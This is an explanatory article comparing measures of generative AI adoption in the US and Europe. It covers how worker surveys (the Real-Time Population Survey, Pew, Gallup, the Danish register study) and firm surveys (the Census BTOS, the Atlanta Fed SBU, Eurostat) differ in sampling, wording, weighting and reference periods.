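# How Bick, Blandin and Deming's generative AI adoption figures compare with other measures of use

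## What do Bick, Blandin and Deming measure, and what have they found?

In May 2026, 45% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs, according to a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, using Census Bureau data.

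Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Both percentages are adoption rates, meaning the share of a stated group (adults, workers or firms) that reports using a technology, however little. Someone who had ChatGPT tidy up one email counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. Adoption rates also depend heavily on which group the researchers chose, what they asked, and how they found people to answer.

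Bick works at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Blandin at Vanderbilt University and Deming at Harvard. Their figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. They added questions on generative AI in 2024, with a pilot in June and the first full wave in August.

### Who answers the survey

The respondents come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Drawing people at random from a list of addresses is slower and much more expensive. Qualtrics, the commercial survey company that runs the fieldwork, has about 15 million people in its panel. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current set-up, in which each completed survey costs $5.50 and the respondent can receive 30 to 50 percent of that, or $1.65 to $2.75.

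Those 15 million people are not a random sample, so Qualtrics sends invitations to particular demographic groups, aiming for about 5,000 respondents per wave who resemble the country's population in age, sex, education, income, region and other characteristics. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time and people who won't promise to give their best answers. Its staff then remove around 10% of the remaining responses because they look suspicious.

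Bick, Blandin and Deming benchmark their survey against the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of the labor force. They copy its questions on demographics and work, word for word where they can, and run their own survey at about the same time of the month. This lets them check their survey against the CPS and build survey weights, which make some respondents count more than others so that the sample matches the population.

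Bick, Blandin and Deming weight their sample to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), using a method called raking. In the pooled August and November 2024 waves, people with no more than a high school education made up 32.9% of the sample but 37.1% of the CPS, so each of them should count for about 1.13 people. Applying that correction throws off the balance on age, so the algorithm adjusts for age, which disturbs another characteristic, and it keeps cycling until all the characteristics match at once. In the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they report matching 295 categories, including employment status and broad occupation.

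Weights can only correct for traits that both surveys record. If panel members use AI more than other people of the same age, schooling and job, raking will not reveal the difference. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but respond that the RPS gives similar results to government surveys on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which they used to select the sample. This is decent evidence that the panel is typical in its working life, but weaker evidence that it is typical in its use of AI, because people mostly use AI on a screen and everyone in the panel has chosen to spend spare time filling in surveys on a screen.

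### What the survey asks

Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI as artificial intelligence that "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts", with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. The definition includes product names because some people know ChatGPT but don't know that it is generative AI.

Employed respondents then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which produces the 45% figure. They are also asked "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?", while people without a job see only "Do you use Generative AI?" Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user in the overall rate. The work rate is a share of employed people, while the overall rate is a share of all adults aged 18 to 64.

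In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) borrowed their wording from a question the CPS began asking in 1984, whether workers used a computer for their job, so that they could compare the two technologies. They found that workers took up generative AI about as fast as they had taken up the PC. Because of the borrowed wording, the question has no reference period, so someone who used generative AI that morning and someone who used it twice in the past several months could both answer yes.

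Follow-up questions fix this by having people who say yes report how many days they used generative AI last week. Those who did not use it last week say whether they used it in the last four weeks. The answers give three rates of use at work for the same respondents. In August 2024, 33.3% of workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, 28.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12.1% had used it every workday. By May 2026, the any-use rate was 45.2% and last-week use had reached 39.2%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the last-week figure for the second quarter.

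Counting only people who used generative AI in the last week, instead of everyone who reports any use, lowers the adoption rate by five or six percentage points. Counting only those who used it every day lowered the rate by almost two thirds in August 2024. Anyone comparing the RPS with another survey needs to know which of these three measures they are using.

People who used generative AI in the last week vary widely in how much they use it. In November 2024, a fifth of those who used it for work spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it, while 37% spent an hour or more. Across all workers, including those who don't use it, the share of work hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, which is still far below the 45% adoption figure.

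### The figures since August 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming publish their results in three series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. These series run to May 2026. The figures for August 2026, the latest wave, are from the project's own website, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

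| Wave | Overall (% of adults) | For work (% of employed) | Outside work (% of adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| November 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| February 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| May 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| August 2025 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| November 2025 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| February 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 51.3 |
| May 2026 | 61.8 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
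| August 2026 | 60.8 | 40.5 | – |

Overall use rose in every wave up to May 2026, but work use fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in November 2024 and did not pass its starting level until May 2025.

Workers probably didn't cut back much on generative AI in late 2024, if at all. The share using it fell by 2.3 points between August and November, but with samples of 3,238 and 3,697 workers, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.2 points or more in one comparison out of twenty, and weighting widens that margin. The drop was also concentrated among everyday users, who fell from 12.1% to 9.1% of workers, while the share using it on some days rose slightly. In November, Bick, Blandin and Deming split the "some days" option into "one day" and "multiple days", so a few people may have changed their answer because the new options described their use better.

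The August 2026 fall in adoption at work, from 45.2% to 40.5%, is harder to dismiss because it is about twice what sampling noise would normally produce. The share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell, from 6.3% to 5.3%. Bick, Blandin and Deming give no reason for the decline. On the same page, under the same date, they also put adoption at work at "~44%" when comparing generative AI with the PC. Either the ~44% is left over from an earlier wave or the 40.5% is not quite the same measure as the 45.2%. Until there is another wave, the May 2026 figure is the safer one to quote for work. The overall adoption rate fell by only one point, which is well within sampling noise.

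Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher pooled nearly 14,000 workers from the four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They found that at least one worker in five used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that the rate exceeded 70% in only 16% of occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), their Equitable Growth summary, reports the highest rate among computer and information research scientists (87.3%) and the lowest among animal caretakers (5.3%).

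### Why the 2024 figures went up

The February 2025 version of Bick and colleagues' paper reported lower figures. Pooling the August and November 2024 waves, it found that 39.6% of adults used generative AI and 26.5% of workers used it for their jobs. The table above, based on the same respondents, shows overall use of 44.6% in August and 46.3% in November.

Bick, Blandin and Deming changed their view of their opening question. Every wave before August 2025 began with a screening question that asked whether respondents had heard of generative AI before the survey. People who said no skipped the rest of the module and so counted as non-users.

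To test this, in August 2025 the authors randomly assigned respondents to two groups. Group 1 got the old sequence. Group 2 went straight to the question about use, and only people who said they did not use generative AI were asked why, with "had not heard of it" among the possible reasons. The share who had heard of generative AI was 79.6% in Group 1 and 88.4% in Group 2. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so the screener had been excluding both users and non-users.

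Bick and colleagues suggest that some respondents said they had never heard of generative AI because they correctly guessed that this answer would let them skip further questions. Respondents earned two dollars a survey, so they had a reason to finish quickly.

The size of the correction follows almost directly. If use among the aware is the same either way, total use should rise in proportion to awareness:

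39.6% × (88.4 / 79.6) ≈ 44.0%

The revised figure for late 2024 is 45%, so the rough calculation accounts for most of the revision. It is less accurate for work, where it raises 26.5% to 29.4%, compared with revised rates of 33.3% and 31.0%. In the actual procedure, the authors gave users in the old design more weight until their numbers matched Group 2. They did this separately by sex, age, education and employment status, and for use at work and at home, then applied the same adjustment to the 2024 waves.

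In the February 2025 version, Bick, Blandin and Deming put awareness in the 2024 surveys at 74.5%, but in the later appendix they put it at 79.4% for August 2024. They do not reconcile the two figures. The difference matters a little, because the same calculation starting from 74.5% gives 47% overall and 31% at work.

The larger issue is that nobody ran the experiment in 2024, so the reweighting assumes that the screener missed the same proportion of users then as it did a year later. In support, Bick, Blandin and Deming point out that the share of people who said they had heard of generative AI under the old sequence barely moved, from 79.4% in August 2024 to 79.6% in August 2025. But the share who answered truthfully could still have changed. If fewer people really had heard of generative AI in 2024, which seems likely enough, then more of the noes were honest, the screener missed fewer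 users, and the correction is too big. True use in 2024 would then have been below 45%, and growth since then would have been faster than the revised series implies.

The adjustment also leaves out how often people use AI, so the last-week and daily rates for 2024 rely on the assumption that users the screener missed were about as active as similar users it captured. Bick, Blandin and Deming got very similar results when they included frequency but used less demographic detail.

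The revised figures are still better than the original ones, because the randomized comparison is good evidence that the screener pushed reported use down, and a correction of roughly the right size is better than none. Mixing original and revised figures overstates growth. Comparing the original 39.6% with May 2026's 61.8% suggests a gain of 22 points, but the gain is about 17 points on the revised figures.

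### The check on a second panel

Before this was known, Bick, Blandin and Deming had tried to find out whether Qualtrics's panel was unusual. In December 2024 they put their questions into the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 that uses a different company's panel. Of 4,698 respondents, 40.7% used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in the RPS. The rates for use at work were 27.1% in the SWAA and 26.5% in the RPS.

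The SWAA and RPS results match closely, though less so for heavy use. In the SWAA, 6.6% of workers used generative AI every workday, compared with 9.0% in the RPS. The match shows that the 2024 result was not a quirk of one company's recruiting or one batch of respondents.

Comparing the RPS with the SWAA can't rule out a bias that both panels share. If people who take online surveys for money were ten points more likely to use AI than otherwise identical people who don't, both estimates would be ten points too high and would still agree. Bick, Blandin and Deming also weighted the SWAA responses by the RPS method, because the SWAA's own weights implied that only 59% of people had jobs, compared with about 76% in the CPS. That was reasonable, but it means that the two estimates shared their questions and weighting method as well as their type of respondent.

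The awareness screener was an example of this. Two panels agreed on about 40%, but within a year Bick, Blandin and Deming had decided that the answer was closer to 45%. The screener had made the estimate too low, whereas an excess of keen computer users would make it too high, and comparing one opt-in panel with another can't show by how much. Bick and colleagues note that 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 live in a household with internet access, so leaving out people who are offline can't matter much. But many people with internet access would never join a survey panel. Testing whether their absence affects the results requires a sample drawn from postal addresses, like the Pew Research Center's.

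## Do other surveys of individuals and workers find the same rates?

People can join the Pew Research Center's survey panel only by invitation. Pew draws households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, writes to them with a small incentive, and picks the adult with the next birthday. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 panel members in February 2026, including 189 by telephone so that people without internet access could take part. If opt-in panels like the RPS's attract people who are unusually fond of AI, Pew's adoption rates should be lower than the RPS's.

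Pew's panel is also subject to selection. Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment surveys, many of those later dropped out, and the cumulative response rate for the February survey was 3%. But Pew weights its sample by how often people use the internet, as well as by demographics, religion, voting and volunteering. Bick, Blandin and Deming weight theirs by demographics and work, which are less closely related to how much people like using screens.

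### The check on ChatGPT use in 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 28% of respondents used ChatGPT in the August and November 2024 waves of the RPS. They called this consistent with surveys that don't require internet access, including one by Pew. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 23% of all adults had used it in early 2024, including 43% of those under 30 and 6% of those 65 and older. Excluding adults 65 and older, whom the RPS doesn't survey, raises Pew's rate to an estimated 28%.

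The match is partly luck, because Pew asked its question in February and March, at least five months before the RPS waves, and use was growing fast. A year later, Pew's rate for adults under 65 was about 40% on the same calculation. A straight line between the two Pew rates gives roughly 35% for October 2024, seven points above the RPS figure.

Pew also asked whether people had *ever* used ChatGPT, which includes anyone who tried it once and gave up, while Bick and colleagues asked about current use. This probably explains much of the seven-point gap. Both surveys also missed some users because they began with an awareness screener. Scaling the RPS figure by the correction Bick and colleagues later made for overall use would raise it from 28% to about 31%.

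Pew's August 2024 survey is a better comparison because it took place in the same month as the first full RPS wave and asked about AI chatbots in general. It found that 33% of all adults had used one, while 28% had never heard of them and so skipped the question. Pew's ChatGPT figures suggest that about a tenth of people over 65 had used a chatbot, which implies an estimated rate of 38% to 41% among adults under 65. The RPS rate for late 2024 was 39.6% before its screener was corrected.

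### The same comparison in February 2026

By 2026 neither survey had an awareness screener. Gottfried and colleagues asked everyone, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot", naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and 49% said yes, compared with an overall RPS rate of 57.9% that month.

Most of that gap comes from age. Only 23% of people aged 65 and older used chatbots. Pew's rates for three younger groups can be combined into an estimate for ages 18 to 64, using the age mix in the CPS figures that Bick and colleagues report. The age bands don't line up exactly, so the estimate splits two CPS bands in half.

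| Age | Share of adults aged 18–64 | Use chatbots (Pew) | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 26% | 66% | 17.2 |
| 30–49 | 43% | 61% | 26.2 |
| 50–64 | 31% | 42% | 13.0 |
| All 18–64 | 100% | – | 56.4 |

The 56% estimate is 1.5 percentage points below the RPS rate, a difference within sampling error. The RPS should also give a slightly higher number because its definition is slightly broader, covering image generators such as Midjourney as well as chatbots.

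The RPS, which uses a panel of paid volunteers, and Pew, which draws its panel from postal addresses, found nearly the same rate in the same month. This is the best available evidence on whether using volunteers biases the RPS, and it is reassuring. A ten-point bias in the RPS is unlikely unless Pew's panel had much the same bias.

The surveys disagree on how often people use AI. In Pew's survey, 49% of chatbot users said they used one about once a day or more. The adoption monitor in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) puts daily users at about a quarter of all users, although its overall rate of 62% for May 2026 matches the RPS. Pew asked for a general impression ("About how often"), while Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people to count the days they used AI last week. Someone who uses ChatGPT most days but skipped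 Sunday could therefore count as a daily user in Pew's survey but not in theirs.

Both surveys also miss people who use AI without going to a chatbot. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. That is 11 points more than the share who use chatbots, so at least a tenth of adults read AI output but count as non-users. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call their own adoption rates a lower bound for this reason.

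### Why Pew has two very different figures for work

Pew has two measures of AI use at work. In September 2025, 21% of workers said at least some of their work was done with AI. In February 2026, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

Pew Research Center (2025) got the lower figure by asking workers "how much of your work is done with AI?" The options were all, most, some, not much, none and not sure, and the 21% is the total for the first three. Another 27% chose "not much", and 12% weren't asked because they hadn't heard of AI being used in workplaces. For the higher figure, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "For tasks at work". A worker who has a chatbot polish an email once a month would answer yes to this question and could reasonably answer "not much" to the other.

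Growth can explain only five or six points of the 17-point difference. Work use in the RPS rose by six points between August 2025 and February 2026. The polling company Gallup recorded a five-point rise over the same months, from 45% (Kemp 2025, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 50% (Kemp 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Adding that growth to Pew's 21% gives 26% or 27%, which leaves at least 11 points to be explained by the change of question.

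Counting everyone who chose "not much" as a user would raise Pew's September figure to 48%, well above its February figure. But the September question wasn't limited to generative AI, and its introduction described AI as something that collects data and makes decisions, so workers may have been thinking of scheduling software or fraud detection. Some people probably also chose "not much" to mean almost nothing. The 21% is a reasonable measure of how many workers use AI for a noticeable share of their job, but it is not an adoption rate in the RPS sense.

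Pew's 38% is more comparable to the RPS rate for work, which was 43.4% in the same month. Some of the remaining five-point gap must come from the few workers over 65 in Pew's sample. Pew also asked only about chatbots, and it asked about work only if people said they used them, so it would miss a programmer who uses an AI coding tool every day but doesn't think of it as a chatbot. The RPS panel may also over-represent people who use AI at work, which could account for a few points of the gap.

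### Gallup's higher rate

Gallup also recruits its panel by random sampling, but its rates for work are higher than the RPS rates. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp (2026) reports that 52% of US employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty percent used it a few times a week or more, and 15% daily. The RPS rate for work in May was 45.2%.

The most likely reason is the wording of Gallup's question, which asks employees how often they use AI in their role. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) lists seven choices, from daily to never, with "a few times a year" in the middle. Gallup counts everyone who answers "a few times a year" or more often as a user, so its headline rate has a reference period of about a year. People who tried AI at work three times last spring can choose "a few times a year", but many of them would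 say no if asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Gallup's question also covers all kinds of AI, not just generative AI.

For frequent use, Gallup's figure is instead the lower one, at 30% compared with the 39.2% of workers in the RPS who had used generative AI in the previous week. But the RPS figure includes workers who used it only once that week, while Gallup's category requires a few uses.

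Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds figures for August 2026. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* gives the rates of frequent and daily use for the end of 2025.

| Period | Gallup: any use (%) | Gallup: few times a week or more (%) | Gallup: daily (%) | RPS: for work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 | 37.4 |
| Late 2025 | 46 | 26 | 12 | 40.7 |
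| February 2026 | 50 | 28 | 13 | 43.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52 | 30 | 15 | 45.2 |
| August 2026 | 53 | 32 | 16 | 40.5 |

For four quarters the gap between the two any-use rates stayed between five and eight points, as one would expect from differently worded measures of the same trend. In August 2026 it jumped to more than twelve, because the RPS rate fell by almost five points while Gallup's rose by one. Gallup's any-use question looks back over a year, so it would be slow to register a recent drop, but its measures of frequent and daily use would show one quickly, and both also rose. The RPS drop is therefore more likely to reflect something unusual about the August wave than a real fall in AI use among American workers.

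### The survey that shows a decline

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) ran a third series of surveys of American workers for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, with six waves between December 2024 and March 2026 and about 25,100 respondents in all. They copied the RPS question about work word for word. They put adoption in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025, close to the RPS, but adoption fell in their series late that year, while the RPS rate rose and Gallup's measure of frequent use rose slightly.

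Hartley and colleagues link the decline to falling interest in generative AI, citing a drop in Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". This isn't very convincing, because people search for a product's name when they are new to it, and regular users have the app or a bookmark. A real loss of interest should also have shown up in the other two surveys.

Their method may also be part of the explanation. Their respondents are drawn at random from a panel run by Dynata, a commercial survey company, so the sample includes only people who joined the panel. The survey ends for anyone who says they have not heard of generative AI or have never used it, and only the remaining respondents are asked about work. These screening questions probably affect the level of the series, but they could produce a decline only if people became more inclined to answer no.

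The weighting is a more likely explanation. Hartley and colleagues weight their sample to match the working population using two education groups, four age groups and four racial groups. Unlike Bick, Blandin and Deming, they don't describe weighting by occupation, even though AI use varies widely between jobs. If one wave included fewer managers and programmers than the last, measured adoption would fall even if nobody's behavior changed. With around 4,200 respondents per wave, chance alone can also move the rate by about two percentage points between waves.

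The series has been sensitive to such choices before. Adoption in spring 2025 was 43.2% in an earlier version of the paper, but in the July 2026 version it had reached only about 30% by the end of the first quarter of 2025. Nobody has shown what caused the late-2025 decline, and the decline is weak evidence that use at work actually fell.

### Danish workers and their employers

The Danish study is the most carefully sampled of the worker surveys. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two survey rounds, at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, and about 25,000 gave complete answers each time (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*).

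Because the invitations went to people in government registers, Humlum and Vestergaard could link respondents' answers to their jobs, earnings and hours. They could also check that respondents were similar in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth to the people they were meant to represent.

Humlum and Vestergaard also randomly varied the reward for taking part. A larger reward draws in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, so if people keener to take surveys were also keener AI users, the groups offered different rewards should have given different answers. They report that their findings were similar among workers who were more and less willing to take part. This directly tests whether opting in biases the results, but only in Denmark, and it doesn't cover people whom no reward would persuade.

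Both rounds covered just 11 occupations, chosen because AI chatbots could save time on their tasks:

- accountants, financial advisors and legal professionals
- software developers and IT support specialists
- journalists, marketing professionals and teachers
- customer support specialists, HR professionals and office clerks

Adoption in 2024 depended heavily on whether employers encouraged and supported chatbot use. Where employers neither encouraged it nor provided a company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once, and 7% used one daily. The share who had used one was 57% where employers only provided a company chatbot, 69% where they only provided training, and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily.

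These comparisons adjust for occupation, age, gender and experience, and the pattern remains when Humlum and Vestergaard also account for the firm's characteristics and the worker's mix of tasks. They still call it descriptive. An employer might start encouraging chatbots because its staff already use them. But similar firms often made different choices. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations.

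The Danish rates cover only 11 occupations, so they aren't directly comparable with the RPS figure for all workers, which includes cooks, drivers and animal caretakers. In November 2024, 31% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. That is ten points below the Danish rate in workplaces that did nothing to promote it, but the gap doesn't show that Danes use AI more than Americans in the same occupations. Suppose that in both countries 65% of workers in the 11 occupations and 25% of all other workers used AI, and that the 11 occupations made up a quarter of all jobs. The national rate would be 35% in each country, so comparing one country's national rate with the other's rate for the 11 occupations would show a 30-point gap even though the countries were identical. A fair comparison would be between workers in the same occupation, such as Danish and American teachers or Danish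 and American developers.

The wording also differs, since having used a chatbot at work at least once is a lower bar than using generative AI for one's job. The two Danish rounds are not directly comparable with each other either. The 2023 round covered only ChatGPT, while the 2024 round covered all AI chatbots, so any increase between them combines growth in use with the effect of a broader question.

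Humlum and Vestergaard write that take-up in Denmark is comparable to that in the United States, and that their adoption patterns align with those of Bick, Blandin and Deming. That may well be true for people in the same kind of job, but it is less certain for the two workforces as a whole, because surveys in neighboring Sweden have found lower rates than in the US.

### The United States and Europe

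Those Swedish figures come from *Mind the Gap*, for which Bick and colleagues asked the RPS question in seven countries. In January and February 2026 they surveyed roughly 3,000 people in each country, all employed and at work in the previous week. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. Within Europe, the rates ranged from 25.6% in Italy to 36.3% in the United Kingdom, with France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden in between.

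They used a different survey company from the RPS, Bilendi, and still got almost the same US rate as the February RPS wave. Bilendi also recruits its panel online, so this match has the same limits as the SWAA check. Government statistical agencies in Europe provide a more independent check. They ask people whether they have used generative AI tools in the last three months, and for what purpose, and Bick and colleagues report that the resulting rates for workers are similar to their own.

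The two American series agree less well on growth. In the international survey, US adoption rose 3.6 points from the previous round in May and June 2025, so the earlier rate was about 39%. The RPS rate was 35.1% in May 2025 and rose more than eight points over roughly the same period. The May 2025 RPS wave still had its awareness screener, so if the later correction was too small, the RPS overstates growth since then. However, Gallup's rate rose ten points between the second quarter of 2025 and February 2026, which is closer to the RPS increase.

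Bick and colleagues used a standard statistical method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to estimate how much of the 11-point gap between the US and Europe would remain if European workers had the same characteristics as American ones. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics accounted for 55% of the gap, or about six points. When they also included whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, the differences accounted for nearly all of it.

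This agrees with the Danish evidence on encouragement, but not on training. Workers whose employers provided AI tools were also more likely to use AI. Training did not predict use in these seven countries, but Danish workers who had received only training used chatbots far more than those whose employers had done nothing. Neither study proves that encouragement causes use. American employers may be quicker to encourage AI partly because more of their workers were already using it.

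## Why do surveys of firms report lower adoption than surveys of workers?

Most surveys of American workers put AI use on the job between 38% and 53% in 2026. Estimates from surveys of American firms vary far more. For the end of 2025, the Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of firms used AI, while a Federal Reserve survey of executives implied that 78% of employees worked at firms that did. Crane, Green and Soto (2025) compared 16 surveys of AI use at work, and Allen reports that the estimates for mid-2024 already ranged from about 5% to 40%.

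### The Census Bureau's survey

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million private nonfarm businesses with employees. It divides them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every 12 weeks.

Most firms don't reply to the Bureau's survey. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) reports a response rate of about 16% in the winter of 2023–24, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports around 10% two winters later. The later survey still collected about 117,000 responses in 12 weeks, and the Bureau weights the responses to correct for firms that don't answer.

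From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording left out simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The figures since then come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

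| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7 |
| Early 2025 | same | 7 |
| October 2025 | same | 10 |
| Mid-November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3 |
| Early May 2026 | same | 19.5 |
| Early October 2026 | same | 24.6 |
| Early November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0 |

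The last row reflects an executive order. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", with new examples, according to software developer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Reported use barely changed. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

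### Counting firms and counting employees

The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to business executives every month. In November 2025, 1,032 executives said which of seven kinds of AI technology their firms used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation with large language models, the software behind ChatGPT. Counting only language models, the rate was 54%.

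Both SBU rates are employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. They therefore approximate the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The usual BTOS rate is firm-weighted, so a five-person bakery counts as much as a national supermarket chain.

This matters because most firms are tiny and most people don't work for them. The table below applies the size shares that Allen reports, first to invented adoption rates and then to real BTOS rates, which Willison averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026.

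| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Invented adoption rate | BTOS adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 15% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 30% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 80% | 40.7% |
| **Firm-weighted** | | | **16%** | **23%** |
| **Employment-weighted** | | | **54%** | **34%** |

With the invented rates, the two calculations are:

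Firm-weighted: (0.95 × 15) + (0.026 × 25) + (0.015 × 30) + (0.009 × 80) ≈ 16%

Employment-weighted: (0.266 × 15) + (0.076 × 25) + (0.097 × 30) + (0.562 × 80) ≈ 54%

If three quarters of the staff in adopting firms used AI, 40% of all workers would use it. So a survey of firms could correctly report 16% adoption while a survey of workers in the same economy correctly reported 40%.

In the real economy, adoption among large firms is far below 80%, according to the BTOS. The 34% in the last column is probably too low, though, because it treats all firms with 250 or more employees alike. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a proper employment-weighted rate of 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, when the firm-weighted rate was 18%. This is slightly above the roughly 30% that Willison found for the largest size class at about the same time, which suggests that very large employers use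 AI more than firms with a few hundred staff. If the ratio between the two weighted rates stayed the same, the employment-weighted rate had reached about 41% by October 2026.

In November 2025 the RPS put adoption among workers at 41%, 23 points above the firm-weighted BTOS rate. Weighting the BTOS by employment narrows the gap to nine points, but this comparison assumes that everyone at an adopting firm uses AI. If only three quarters do, the BTOS implies that 24% of workers use it, which leaves a gap of 17 points unexplained.

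### Was it the wording?

In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors argue that the gap between firm and worker surveys came mostly from how the Census Bureau phrased its question. Allen gives more weight to whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people than to wording.

The argument from wording rests on a European survey of firms, run by national statistics offices and coordinated by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency. In 2025 it covered 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. Respondents see a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and tick the ones their firm uses. Those who tick any then say which business functions the firm uses AI for.

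About 20% of EU firms used AI for some purpose, but only 4% used it for production. Marketing and sales were the most common uses. Countries with more use in production also had more use overall, with a correlation of 0.86, and Bick and colleagues used this relationship to estimate overall use among American firms from the narrower BTOS rate. The BTOS rate of 7% in early 2025 implied overall use of 34%, about the same as in the Netherlands. The October 2025 rate of 10% implied 45.4%.

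A few weeks later the Census Bureau did ask a broader question, and got 17%.

The new wording added about seven points to the adoption rate, much less than the 35 implied by extrapolating from the European pattern. This may be because the old American question was never as narrow as the European one. A European firm that used AI to write advertisements had a separate box for marketing, but an American firm had only one question and may have counted advertising as part of producing its goods or services. If so, the old BTOS rate already included some of the wider use, and comparing it with Europe's production rate counted that use twice.

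Bick and colleagues acknowledge the shortfall and offer other reasons for it. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but they find that doing the same with BTOS data makes little difference. They put more weight on the European survey's list of technologies. Someone who says no to a general question about AI may say yes on seeing "speech recognition", because it reminds them of the software that transcribes the firm's meetings. They cite two sets of questions that the Bureau added to the BTOS for a few months each. The first listed 18 AI technologies and the second 15 business functions, and both produced higher adoption figures than the standard question.

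Those supplements are weaker evidence than they look, because their questions covered the last six months instead of the last two weeks. A firm that tried an AI tool in the summer and dropped it could truthfully answer no to the standard question and yes to the supplement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the second supplement, still puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18%. A detailed list may well raise the measured rate, but no published BTOS results suggest that the rate would double.

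Allen's ordering fits the American numbers better, because changing the question raised the BTOS rate by about seven points and weighting it by employment raises it by another 14. Bick and colleagues also point out that in Europe worker adoption exceeds firm adoption by only four points on average, once firms report AI use for any purpose. But the European firm rates count every firm equally, so they don't estimate how many people work at firms that use AI, and the small gap doesn't show that workers and employers agree.

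### What accounts for the rest

The surveys' different reference periods explain little of the gap. The BTOS covers two weeks, while the main RPS question has no time limit. Counting only people who used generative AI in the previous week lowers the RPS rate by five or six points, and a two-week limit would presumably lower it by less.

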